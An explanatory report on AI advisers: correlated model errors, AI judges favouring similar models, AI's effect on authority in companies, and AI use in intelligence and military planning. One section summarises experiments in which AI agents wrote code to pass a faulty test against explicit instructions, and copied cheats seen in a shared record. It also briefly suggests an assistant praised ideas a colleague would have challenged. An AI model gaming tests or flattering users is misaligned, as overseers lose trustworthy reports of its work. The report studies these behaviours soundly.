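If two reviewers each accept a quarter of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, both accept 13 per cent of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 11 per cent. If r stays at 0.36 but each reviewer accepts only a fifth of false claims, it falls to just under 10 per cent. Choosing better reviewers can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing less similar ones.

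Gorbett and colleagues compared the errors of 15 models from five families, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims in different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8 per cent in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share was slightly higher in different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4. Kohli's results were similar. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies, and a panel with only the best model from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges.

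A second model may also judge the first too leniently. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. An agency should test whether a second model catches its main model's known mistakes before buying it as a checker.

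Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. An analyst can ask two models whether Taiwan's gas will last more than three weeks, and separately whether it will last three weeks or less. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. In the researchers' tests, this method caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as both models being right.

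Private data is the most promising of these remedies and the least tested. The experiments above gave every model the same question and background material, but government departments often hold different information. Suppose each department's error is the sum of a misjudgement by the shared model and an independent error in the department's own evidence. Then r is the share of the error variance that comes from the model. If r is 0.4, five departments are equivalent to 1.9 independent opinions, but to only one if they also use the same documents. Departments would gain more if the private data corrected the model's misjudgement. A transport department that gives the model recent letters from insurers may find the flaw in the escort plan, while four departments that rely on the model's general knowledge miss it.

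The tools that models use can also affect which errors their papers share. A calculator can remove the same arithmetic error from papers written by five models, but if all five take shipping figures from one database, a mistake in the database will appear in every paper.

### Agents can learn one another's faults

Advisers that begin independently may stop being independent once they see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. One of the tests that checked the agents' code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. In teams whose shared record contained only honest work, 4 per cent of agents did so anyway, compared with 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

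Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer checked the work. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped, but 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed an accepted cheat. Behaviour also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

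Vaid studied only programming, where cheating solved a problem that honest work could not. An agent has less reason to copy a faulty premise about gas rationing. But a team of agents drafting an assessment might also take an accepted paragraph as evidence of what its reviewers want. An agency can guard against this by having each agent or analyst finish a draft before seeing the others' drafts. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would not have revealed the influence.

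### When is one common source better?

Several poor advisers can be worse than one good one, even if they are independent. If five independent advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time, well below a single source that is right 85 per cent of the time. For numerical estimates, averaging five advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is only as accurate as using a single unbiased source whose typical error is about 77 per cent of each adviser's. If the correlation is only 0.1, the single source's typical error must be about 53 per cent of each adviser's to match the average.

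Experiments show that a group of models can be less accurate than its best member. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and let each group vote. On the harder questions, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. In Kohli's study, the best single model roughly matched the nine-model panel on one set of questions and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. An agency can benefit from this only if it knows which model is best, which requires testing the models on questions with known answers.

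Mixing models helps more when they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate on one set of questions, but its advantage on mathematics problems was smaller and not statistically significant.

Voting is also a poor way to use several models to look for errors. If only one model out of five flags that nobody will insure the tankers, a vote discards the warning, but a person can check it with a phone call. In Litvak's test, the AI reviewers together found many more of the planted errors than the best one did alone. An agency that investigates every model's warnings can therefore gain a lot from the weaker models, but it will also get more false alarms. If five independent models each wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound statements,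 together they will wrongly flag about 23 per cent.

The choice is harder when many organisations each make their own decision. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with an expected 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some were presumably unsuitable, and good independent recruiters would have rejected them too. But applicants the models misjudged could not count on the next firm to correct the mistake.

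Suppose five governments each decide whether to rely on a shipping route. If they all use the same model, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they make an average of 0.5 mistakes between them each time. If they use independent advisers who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the average is one. The shared model is better if every mistake does the same harm and the harms add up. However, all five governments fail together in 10 per cent of cases with the shared model, and in only 0.032 per cent with independent advisers. If four governments could supply the fifth after a mistake, but nobody could supply all five, the less accurate advisers may be the safer choice.

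## Does AI shift authority inside companies?

When all of a company's departments consult one AI model, the same managers may still make every decision. Alternatively, staff may stop consulting some of those managers, who would then lose influence while keeping their titles. Economists have a theory of which questions employees settle themselves and which they pass upwards, and it gives reasons to expect that AI could move authority either up or down the hierarchy.

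### Who answers the hard questions

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a company as a knowledge hierarchy. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones to managers who specialize in them, because training everyone to handle everything would cost too much.

Suppose a retailer's junior analysts each face 20 pricing questions a week and refer the four hardest to a manager. The manager spends an hour on each referred question, so a 40-hour week is enough for ten analysts. The table shows what could happen if the retailer gives AI to the analysts or to the manager.

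| | Questions each analyst refers | Manager's time per question | Analysts per manager | Share of questions the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 60 minutes | 10 | 20% |
| AI helps the analysts | 2 | 60 minutes | 20 | 10% |
| AI helps the manager | 4 | 30 minutes | 20 | 20% |
| AI helps the manager, and the retailer hires less experienced analysts | 8 | 30 minutes | 10 | 40% |

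The span of control, or number of people per manager, is ten both without AI and in the last row, but in the last row the manager decides twice as many of each analyst's questions as without AI. So although the span is easy to count from an organisation chart, it is a poor guide to who decides.

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, use a simplified version of the theory that explains why the retailer might hire less experienced analysts. Rank the problems from the most common to the rarest. The company then does best to train its workers up to the problem z at which

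a = h·f(z)·m,

where a is the cost of learning to solve one more kind of problem, f(z) is how often that problem comes up, h is the manager's time per question, and m is the cost of that time. Cheaper information lowers a, so it pays to teach workers about rarer problems, and they decide more for themselves. Cheaper communication lowers h, so it pays to teach them only the commonest problems and let them ask about the rest.

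Bloom and colleagues use nurses and ambassadors to illustrate the difference between easier access to information and easier communication. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because information is easier to get. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace, but their governments can now make those decisions at home because communication is easier.

The researchers tested the theory on manufacturers in the United States and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom over investment, hiring, new products and marketing when they had software that combined the company's data on orders, inventory, machines and finance. Design and manufacturing software was similarly associated with more autonomy for production workers. Internal computer networks, which mainly make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both groups.

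Companies that already trusted their plant managers might simply have bought more data software. To address this possibility, Bloom and colleagues predicted whether each company had the software from its distance to Walldorf, the German home of the leading supplier. The results became stronger with this method, which supports a causal reading, provided that companies near Walldorf did not delegate more for some other reason.

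A language model makes it easier to work out an answer and to take in information from others. An analyst can ask it how a rival's discount will affect margins, and an executive can ask it to condense forty regional reports into two pages. According to the theory, the analyst's use should move decisions down the hierarchy and the executive's use should move them up. Most companies will have both, so the theory makes no single prediction about AI's effect on authority.

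### When the AI's answers need checking

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends the knowledge hierarchy to include AI that sometimes produces confident but wrong output. The kind of data software Bloom and colleagues studied does not invent answers. In the 2025 model, people can check the AI's output only within their own area of knowledge. Companies in the model can use AI at the level of junior workers or experts, either to do tasks or to help people do them.

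| Use of AI | Example | Knowledge the company needs from junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the juniors' tasks | A coding agent writes software and a developer checks it | More |
| Extends what juniors can do | A design tool lets people without design training produce adverts | Less |
| Answers juniors in place of an expert | McKinsey's Lilli platform answers questions about the firm's expertise | Less |
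| Helps experts answer faster | A tool finds past work for a partner who is advising a junior | Less |

In three of the four cases, the company does best by hiring people who know less. Those people may complete more work than their predecessors, but they are less able to notice when the model is wrong. Experts then have to do more of the checking, or nobody does it. An experiment with today's staff would not show this reduction in error detection, because they learned their jobs before the AI arrived.

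Xu and colleagues also find that the span of control, the number of junior workers per expert, first narrows and then widens as AI improves. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and ten experts, and AI takes over the routine work of 20 juniors. The firm still needs all ten experts for the hard questions, so the span falls from ten to eight. Later, the firm keeps 60 better-trained juniors who refer far fewer questions, and it needs only five experts, so the span rises to 12. A company that dismisses its senior staff too early could lose the people who check its work when it needs them most.

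The model is theoretical, but Xu and colleagues cite evidence that fits its early stage. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that companies adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, mostly by hiring less, while senior employment hardly changed. These figures don't measure influence, but having fewer junior staff means fewer people who might raise an objection. Lee and colleagues' experiment on group decisions suggests that many of them would have had little effect on the outcome anyway.

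### Executives who depend less on middle managers

An article in Knowledge at Wharton describes a model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim in which automation shifts decisions from middle managers to executives. Middle managers have influence because they know things about their divisions that executives do not, and they may use that influence to favour their own divisions. Automation makes a division's operations more predictable, so the executive needs less local knowledge and can take back some decisions. Centralised companies gain most by automating uncertain divisions, such as new product development, because executives depend most on managers there. Decentralised companies do better to automate stable operations and leave managers free to deal with change. But as automation gets cheaper, both types tend to centralise.

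In Yildirim's model, automation also makes what managers tell top executives less informative. An executive who takes back a decision from a regional manager may therefore learn less about the region. If the automated forecast is wrong because a large customer is about to leave, a manager who has heard the rumour may not pass it on. Errors would then become harder to find as authority became more concentrated.

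Dogan and colleagues model software that carries out operations, not a chatbot that gives advice. An executive who asks a chatbot about the Brazilian market does not make that market more predictable. The argument applies to advice only if the chatbot can replace what the Brazilian manager knows, or if the executive wrongly believes it can.

The strongest evidence for centralisation comes from an older kind of AI. The Kenan Institute summarises research by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian on predictive analytics, software that forecasts things like demand and machine failures, in American factories. Among more than 25,000 plants, those that used it more had less power to make their own decisions and spent less on managers' pay, and their head offices had more control over gathering data. This seems to contradict Bloom and colleagues' result, since both kinds of software make information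 easier to obtain. The results may differ because plant managers themselves used the software Bloom and colleagues studied, whereas forecasts can go straight to head office. Both findings are associations, however, and a head office that already wanted more control might have bought forecasting software to get it.

A theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026), proposes that centralisation can reinforce itself. Central decisions bring more data to the centre, the data improve the AI system, and the better system justifies centralising more decisions. Under this theory, most employees lose autonomy, except those who manage the AI. If that is right, a company's most influential new advisers might be the people who choose the system's data and instructions, few of whom would be senior managers.

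Companies that adopt AI seem to have fewer layers of management. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, in which companies reduced their management layers after adopting AI, and work by Babina and colleagues with similar results. But when a company removes its regional managers, someone else has to make their decisions. Authority over prices, for example, could spread out to shop managers or become concentrated in the head of sales, and the organisation chart would look the same. Technology companies also hired large numbers of middle managers during the pandemic, so some of these companies would probably have cut managers even without AI.

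### What happened when employees got an assistant

A field experiment from the business school INSEAD gives more direct evidence about who consults whom. It took place at a European technology services firm with 316 employees in 42 teams. Some received an AI assistant customised with the company's information, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, the researchers compared the two groups' positions in the company's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks.

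HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* attributes the research to Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam. It reports that the assistant ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could answer questions about customer histories, product specifications, past communications and procedures. The researchers measured degree centrality, which is the number of direct connections a person has.

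| Average change over three months | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration connections | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Knowledge-sharing connections | +5.2 | +0.8 |

Employees with the assistant approached more colleagues, and more colleagues approached them. The assistant may have made it easier to ask questions, for instance by helping a salesperson put a technical question clearly. That would help explain the increase, which would be surprising if AI only answered questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

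*The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, one of two versions of the working paper, reports that technical support staff ("specialists") gained more centrality in the knowledge network than sales staff ("generalists"). The sales staff had the larger increase in projects carried out. HCL Review puts their increase at about 3.6 projects each. One interpretation is that the assistant could replace the sales staff in passing information between people but could not replace the specialists' deeper knowledge, so colleagues had more reason to seek the specialists out.

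The two versions explain the overall result differently. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* proposes that the assistant freed up time for collaboration, while the other version proposes that it acted as a translator between colleagues. Both also propose that the assistant made its users more valuable sources of knowledge. An average rise in connections fits all three explanations, so it cannot show which is right.

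The two versions also differ on what the researchers randomised. One says they assigned "42 teams" to use the assistant or not, and the other says "members of 42 teams". If they assigned whole teams, there are only 42 independent units of about 7.5 people each. With a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, the 316 employees provide as much information as about 191 independent people, and with a correlation of 0.3, only about 107. If they assigned individuals, the sample is effectively larger, but people with the assistant worked beside people without it and could pass on its answers. The reported differences are probably large enough to hold under either design, but how certain they are depends on which one the researchers used and whether their analysis allowed for it.

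Users of the assistant seem to have formed most of their new connections with each other. A new connection between a user and a non-user adds one to both people's totals, but non-users gained only about one connection on average. This inference assumes that the two groups were of similar size and that non-users did not drop many old contacts. It fits HCL Review's description of the network maps, in which users formed a denser core.

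The assistant may have helped users understand one another's work. But the company also ran training sessions, and sharing those sessions and a new tool gives people something to talk about. Giving the comparison group similar sessions on another subject would have separated the two effects. HCL Review also mentions a survey response rate above 95 per cent, which suggests that the connections were reported by employees rather than observed by researchers. Employees who had just received a heavily promoted collaboration tool might have remembered more collaboration.

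### More advice, or more advice from fewer people?

Average centrality can rise without advice coming from fewer people. In the hypothetical company below, ten employees advise one another, and the total number of requests doubles after the company starts using AI.

| | Requests per person each week | Average | Herfindahl index | Effective number of advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 for everyone | 4 | 0.10 | 10 |
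| After AI, spread evenly | 8 for everyone | 8 | 0.10 | 10 |
| After AI, two people dominate | 28 each for two people, 3 each for the other eight | 8 | 0.26 | 3.9 |

The average is eight in both outcomes, so the INSEAD averages fit either one. Whether the specialists' larger gains point to more concentration depends on how many requests they received before. If each specialist went from two requests a week to nine, and each salesperson from eight to 11, the specialists gained more but the network became more equal.

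To tell these apart, the researchers would need to publish how many colleagues approached each employee before and after the experiment, or at least the share of requests that went to the most-consulted tenth of employees. They probably have these figures, since they needed them to calculate the averages. Even then, a technical support engineer who answers thirty questions a week about software settings may have no say in which customers the company pursues. Data on the subject of each request, and on whether the asker followed the advice, would help measure influence over decisions more directly.

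### Do marketers still need the research department?

The INSEAD assistant made specialists more sought after, but a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble suggests that AI can also let people manage without them. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues first reported the results for 776 professionals in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025). The final version, published in June 2026, covers all 791 who completed the workshop, including 15 with incomplete surveys.

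Small teams of research and development (R&D) and commercial staff normally come up with the company's new products. For one day in 2024, the researchers randomly assigned professionals to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side. The professionals worked on real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals would go to the units' leaders. Expert evaluators scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced.

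| | Number of proposals | Quality compared with people working alone without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations |
| Individual with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made almost no difference to the average. However, pairs with AI produced more top proposals. Among people working alone without AI, 5.8 per cent of proposals reached the top tenth, and the share was 9.2 percentage points higher for pairs with AI. Individuals with AI did not reach the top tenth significantly more often than those without it, but the gap between them and pairs with AI also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061).

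When working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. AI removed this difference, and the two groups' proposals became about equally technical. People who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as teams that included someone more experienced in the task.

A marketer with AI might therefore no longer wait for a chemist before drafting a proposal. Procter & Gamble's executives had told the researchers that it was hard to find time for both sides to meet, so marketers would be tempted to skip the meeting. The chemist would then lose the chance to shape the idea while it was still easy to change. The evaluators also scored how feasible each proposal was, and those scores supported the main findings. But they were judging written ideas from a one-day workshop, before anyone had tried to make the products.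 A model can supply another department's vocabulary, and the evaluators may have had no way to tell whether it had also supplied the judgement. The experiment shows that a marketer with AI can write a good early proposal without R&D, but not that the marketer can find its flaws without them.

AI may make people worse at choosing between their own ideas, which is a reason for caution. Each person or pair produced five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people and pairs with AI. Picking at random would give 20 per cent. If every proposal counts equally, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 24 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The researchers suggest that the AI praised ideas where a colleague would have disagreed, or that people understood ideas less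 well when they had not developed them alone. The AI groups' chosen ideas were still better on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better.

In pairs without AI, proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, which the researchers take as a sign that one partner dominated. Pairs with AI produced a more even mix, so the researchers conclude that AI reduced dominance. The evidence is thin, because the coefficient they used to measure how far proposals fell into two clusters was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it, while a flat distribution with no clusters scores 0.556. A one-sided proposal may also come from two people who agreed. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, so they could check whose suggestions reached the final text.

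They did randomly assign which partner would share a screen and submit the proposal, which is one form of control. Whether that person came from R&D or the commercial side had no significant effect on any outcome. This control brought no measurable influence, at least between near-strangers of similar rank working together for one day.

In many of the final proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI, while in others none did. If a company's marketers and chemists both let the AI write most of their proposals, they depend less on each other and more on the model. Each team's proposals would look more balanced, but more of the company's advice would come from one source.

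### Whose advice wins?

The main analysis of the Procter & Gamble experiment excludes staff above a certain seniority, the people with the most authority, because they all worked alone with AI and weren't randomly assigned to do so. Executives did take part in the experiment on Nvidia's share price, but each made an individual forecast, so they never had to agree on whose advice to follow.

Boards and chief executives mostly choose between proposals written by others. Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests that a director who uses an AI model to question a 300-page acquisition plan would depend less on the chief executive who submitted it. If the chief executive's office supplies the model and selects the documents, the director may depend on that office as much as before while feeling better informed. Researchers could test this by giving some directors an independent assistant and others the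 company's own, then comparing how often each group rejected or changed a proposal.

Studies of ordinary employees also have to distinguish what people do from what they say they do. Workers who say in a survey that they ask colleagues for help less often since they got AI may be thinking of quick factual questions, and may not have noticed that they now have longer conversations with more people. Such a survey would not contradict the INSEAD result, and neither would show whose advice the workers followed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that randomised AI licences within many companies and tracked the time employees spent in Microsoft Teams meetings for up to 24 weeks. Meeting records do not depend on memory, but they do not show whose views prevailed.

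Two registered trials look more closely at relations between ranks. In *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations*, Castro compares branches of a Ugandan bank with and without a customised AI tool to see which kinds of contact with supervisors and colleagues remain essential. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, due to finish in February 2027, will test how AI changes how people work with peers and supervisors. Both could show whether employees stop referring questions upwards, the central prediction of the knowledge hierarchy.

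None of the experiments at INSEAD's partner firm, Procter & Gamble or the companies with Teams records measured whose advice was followed when advisers disagreed. Those cases offer the closest thing to a direct measure of real authority, because when everyone recommends the same option, you can't tell from the decision whose advice mattered. A company could ask its heads of research, sales and finance to record their recommendations before each decision, along with the AI's, and then count how often each one was followed when they differed.

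Measuring whether AI shifts authority inside a company would require data on many decisions. Suppose research and sales disagree on 20 out of 100 product launches, and the chief executive sides with research ten times. After the company introduces AI, they disagree on another 20 and research wins 15. Chance could easily produce that rise from 50 to 75 per cent. AI might also change which disagreements reach the chief executive, for example if the head of sales asks the model first and drops the weaker objections. The company would therefore have to record withdrawn recommendations as well as rejected ones, since minutes of only the final decision would omit both.

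## What has AI changed in intelligence assessment and military planning?

Intelligence agencies record disagreements more carefully than most companies. For example, an American National Intelligence Estimate can include a footnote in which one agency rejects the others' conclusion. But agencies publish few of these records, so outsiders learn about their use of AI mainly from speeches, policy papers and former staff. The speeches often don't distinguish tools that analysts already use from tools that agencies hope to buy.

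### Tools in use and tools on order

In June 2026, the CIA's director said that the widespread adoption of AI was transforming the agency (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He did not name any AI tool that its analysts use, and his most specific claims were about purchasing. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA has now made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and wants to complete most purchases within six months. Faster purchasing may give analysts better tools, but the agency will have less time to find out how each one fails.

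The best-documented tool in use is OSIRIS, which the CIA's open-source branch developed and shares with other agencies. According to the Aspen Institute (2024), it uses a language model to summarise public material and answers questions through a chatbot, but it does not produce analytic products. A Belfer Center (2024) report mentions a "Chat-GPT style" CIA tool for open sources, which is probably OSIRIS.

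The CIA has since brought AI closer to the judgements in its assessments. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency was starting to use AI to analyse other countries' plans and capabilities, according to OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*. Accounts of his speech differ on how much AI contributed to the 2025 intelligence report. Defense One says AI generated it, while *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account by the event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, calls it "AI-assisted", which could describe a report that an analyst had completely rewritten. The host's account also mentions more than 300 AI projects, but these could range from translation tools to systems that draft assessments.

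At the Pentagon, access to AI has grown faster than its use. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a website, GenAI.mil, that gives staff access to commercial models. Nine months later, Canter (2026) wrote in *Automating the Action Officer* that a visitor to the Pentagon would not know that a revolution in office work was under way. Action officers draft papers and collect other offices' comments, so a language model could take over much of their work.

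AI is better established in military operations. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines battlefield data and helps staff choose targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), states that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's model Claude and that American forces have recently used such systems in Iran.

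| Tool or plan | Status | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OSIRIS | In use by 2024 | Summarises public sources and answers questions about them |
| The CIA's report of 2025 | Completed | AI generated it or helped to write it |
| AI "co-workers" for CIA analysts | Announced in April 2026 | Would help draft key judgements and check drafts against standards |
| Maven Smart System | In use | Combines battlefield data and supports targeting |
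| Revised Pentagon principles on targeting | Reported in June 2026 | Would let AI initiate action while a person monitors it |

The last row comes from Insurance Journal (2026), which cites Bloomberg News and says that people currently take the first step. Ratcliffe, by contrast, said that "only people can decide which path to follow". The two statements concern different organisations and could both be true, but neither specifies what a person has to check before the decision counts as theirs.

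### One assessment, from raw data to the minister

Suppose a British minister asks whether a foreign state is running fake social media accounts before an election. An intelligence agency uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to examine 100,000 accounts. The state runs 1,000 of them, though the agency doesn't know this. The classifier catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, so it flags 900 state accounts and 1,980 others. Only 31 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to the state, but an analyst could truthfully write that the system is 98 per cent accurate, because it sorted 97,920 of the 100,000 accounts correctly.

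A language model then summarises the written reports. Two of them blame the same foreign ministry, and the summary counts them as two sources even though one repeats the other. Suppose the analyst started with a 20 per cent chance that the ministry ordered the campaign, and that such a report is three times as likely if it did as if it didn't. One report raises the chance to 43 per cent, and two independent reports would raise it to 69 per cent. On the Probability Yardstick, the scale British analysts use to match words to probabilities, counting the repeated report as a second source changes a "realistic possibility" to "likely".

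At the drafting stage, the model generates the hypothesis that a commercial spam company owns the accounts, then omits it from the draft. Human analysts drop such ideas too. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished documents have always tended to omit rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources. The article proposes that analysts use AI to keep a searchable log of this work and treat the log, rather than the summary, as the main product.

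| Stage | Uncertainty that can disappear | Where a reviewer can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting accounts | Most flagged accounts are innocent | A hand check of a random sample of flagged accounts |
| Summarising reports | Two reports have one origin | The original reports and their sourcing notes |
| Drafting | A spam company could explain the evidence | Earlier drafts and the log of requests to the model |
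| Briefing the minister | "Likely" depends heavily on the classifier | A technical annex, if the analyst wrote one |

A complete log would help a reviewer who already suspects a problem, or an inquiry after a failure. It would help much less in routine reviews, because the reviewer would still have to know which of several hundred entries to open. A model's written explanation of why it dropped a hypothesis may also not match what caused the choice. Checking a random sample of flagged accounts is a more practical safeguard. A reviewer who checked 50 and found that about 35 belonged to ordinary voters would easily see that the flags were unreliable.

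Reviewers also need a fixed draft. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's professional journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that collection, analysis and delivery should run at the same time, with people and AI updating one another. A minister would get new information sooner. But if the text changes every hour, a reviewer may approve a version that the minister never reads, so an agency would need to freeze the wording before an important decision.

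### How senior British officials reacted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) is one of the few studies of how decision-makers handle AI-assisted analysis. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study, which Hughes, Carter and colleagues carried out for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute between June 2023 and January 2024. They reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed an invented election security crisis and received fictitious results from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

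The officials questioned the classifier's results much more than they normally questioned other intelligence. They were more willing to trust AI to identify an event than to work out its cause. They would use its results to start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action without other evidence. In the social media example, they might accept that the accounts were acting together but want a human source or an intercepted message before blaming the ministry.

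This caution would help if the classifier was wrong about most of its targets, but the exercise used invented results and did not test whether officials could tell good results from bad ones. No other group received the same claims from a human source, so some of the extra questions may have reflected a general distrust of AI. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

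The exercise also produced a little evidence on adviser concentration. Officials who understood the technology led the conversation, and others were left out of parts of it. One said they knew so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". An official might know a great deal about the foreign ministry in question and still say nothing because the discussion has turned to error rates. The participants thought a technical expert in the room was essential. That expert could correct a misunderstanding about the 98 per cent figure, but would also become an adviser whom few others there could contradict.

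Hughes and colleagues describe how analysts should condense technical detail before it reaches the minister. Analysts start with several measures of the system's errors, along with information about its training data. They reduce these to two measures, the system's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating influences the choice of words such as "likely" in the final assessment. Some reduction is necessary because a minister cannot use a page of error rates, but the social media example shows why accuracy is a poor measure to keep. When an agency is looking for something rare, a system can be highly accurate even if most of its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are correct would be a better choice.

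The study recommends six changes:

- common terms for describing uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence, and guidance on when assessments should disclose that analysts used AI;
- assessments that non-specialists can read, with technical detail available on request;
- a review of the training that analysts need;
- basic briefings on AI for decision-makers and their staff;
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI;
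- an accreditation scheme with minimum standards for the AI systems that agencies use.

Participants generally thought that a finished assessment need only say that analysts had used AI, and according to the study, not every minor use requires a label. Too much detail could lead ministers to give the AI's contribution more weight. Omitting the label is sensible for spelling corrections, but agencies should at least keep an internal record of minor uses, because Deloitte's citations went wrong during formatting, which would have seemed too minor to label.

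Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and suggest that the expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Familiarity is a weak reason to stop checking, since a little knowledge of AI made people trust it too much in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. A record showing that the system's past results were usually right would be a better reason to end the briefings. The officials in the exercise were also judging clearly labelled output from a classifier. A minister in 2026 is more likely to read fluent prose that does not show what the model contributed, and may not think to ask the questions those officials asked.

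### Arguments from inside the profession

Three articles in the June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence* discuss how AI should change intelligence work. They are practitioners' arguments, not experiments, and they differ on the main danger.

In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin treats intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or watch its missiles, so they delegate collecting information and making sense of it. An analyst who asks a model to interpret reports delegates part of that work again, and the president who trusts the analyst's judgement may not know this. The economists' distinction between formal and real authority also applies, because the analyst may sign the assessment after the model has made most of the choices in it.

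In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is quick and easy to read. Over time, this makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Nobody intends this, and he warns that the effects "rarely manifest as immediate error". If he is right, an agency could count the mistakes in its reports every month and see nothing wrong until a crisis required knowledge that its analysts no longer had.

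That makes his argument hard to test, but an agency could compare how often its analysts reported low confidence before and after it introduced a faster platform. It could also ask analysts to explain, without looking at their screens, what evidence supports a judgement they signed last week. Fewer reports of low confidence would fit his argument, but might also mean that the platform had given analysts better evidence. The agency would therefore need to check whether the more confident judgements were right more often.

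In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, worries more about moving too slowly. He proposes treating the craft of intelligence itself as defined by software, sets out six forms this could take, and calls for investment and policy changes. Without them, he warns, the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it. Customers who can get a passable answer from a commercial chatbot in a minute may stop waiting for an agency's answer. But they would be no better informed if the agency matched the chatbot's speed by giving up the checks that made its own answers more reliable.

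Some practitioners look for a middle course. At the Special Competitive Studies Project's event, the retired CIA executive Wayne McCool said that analysts should be free to experiment with AI as long as its unrefined output does not reach policymakers. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recommends that agencies modernise their analytic standards and compete on rigour rather than speed. The current American standards, from 2015, already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. In principle, those rules cover a model's summary, but they give reviewers no guidance on how to judge a source that may summarise the same documents differently the next time.

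### Would a duty to challenge help?

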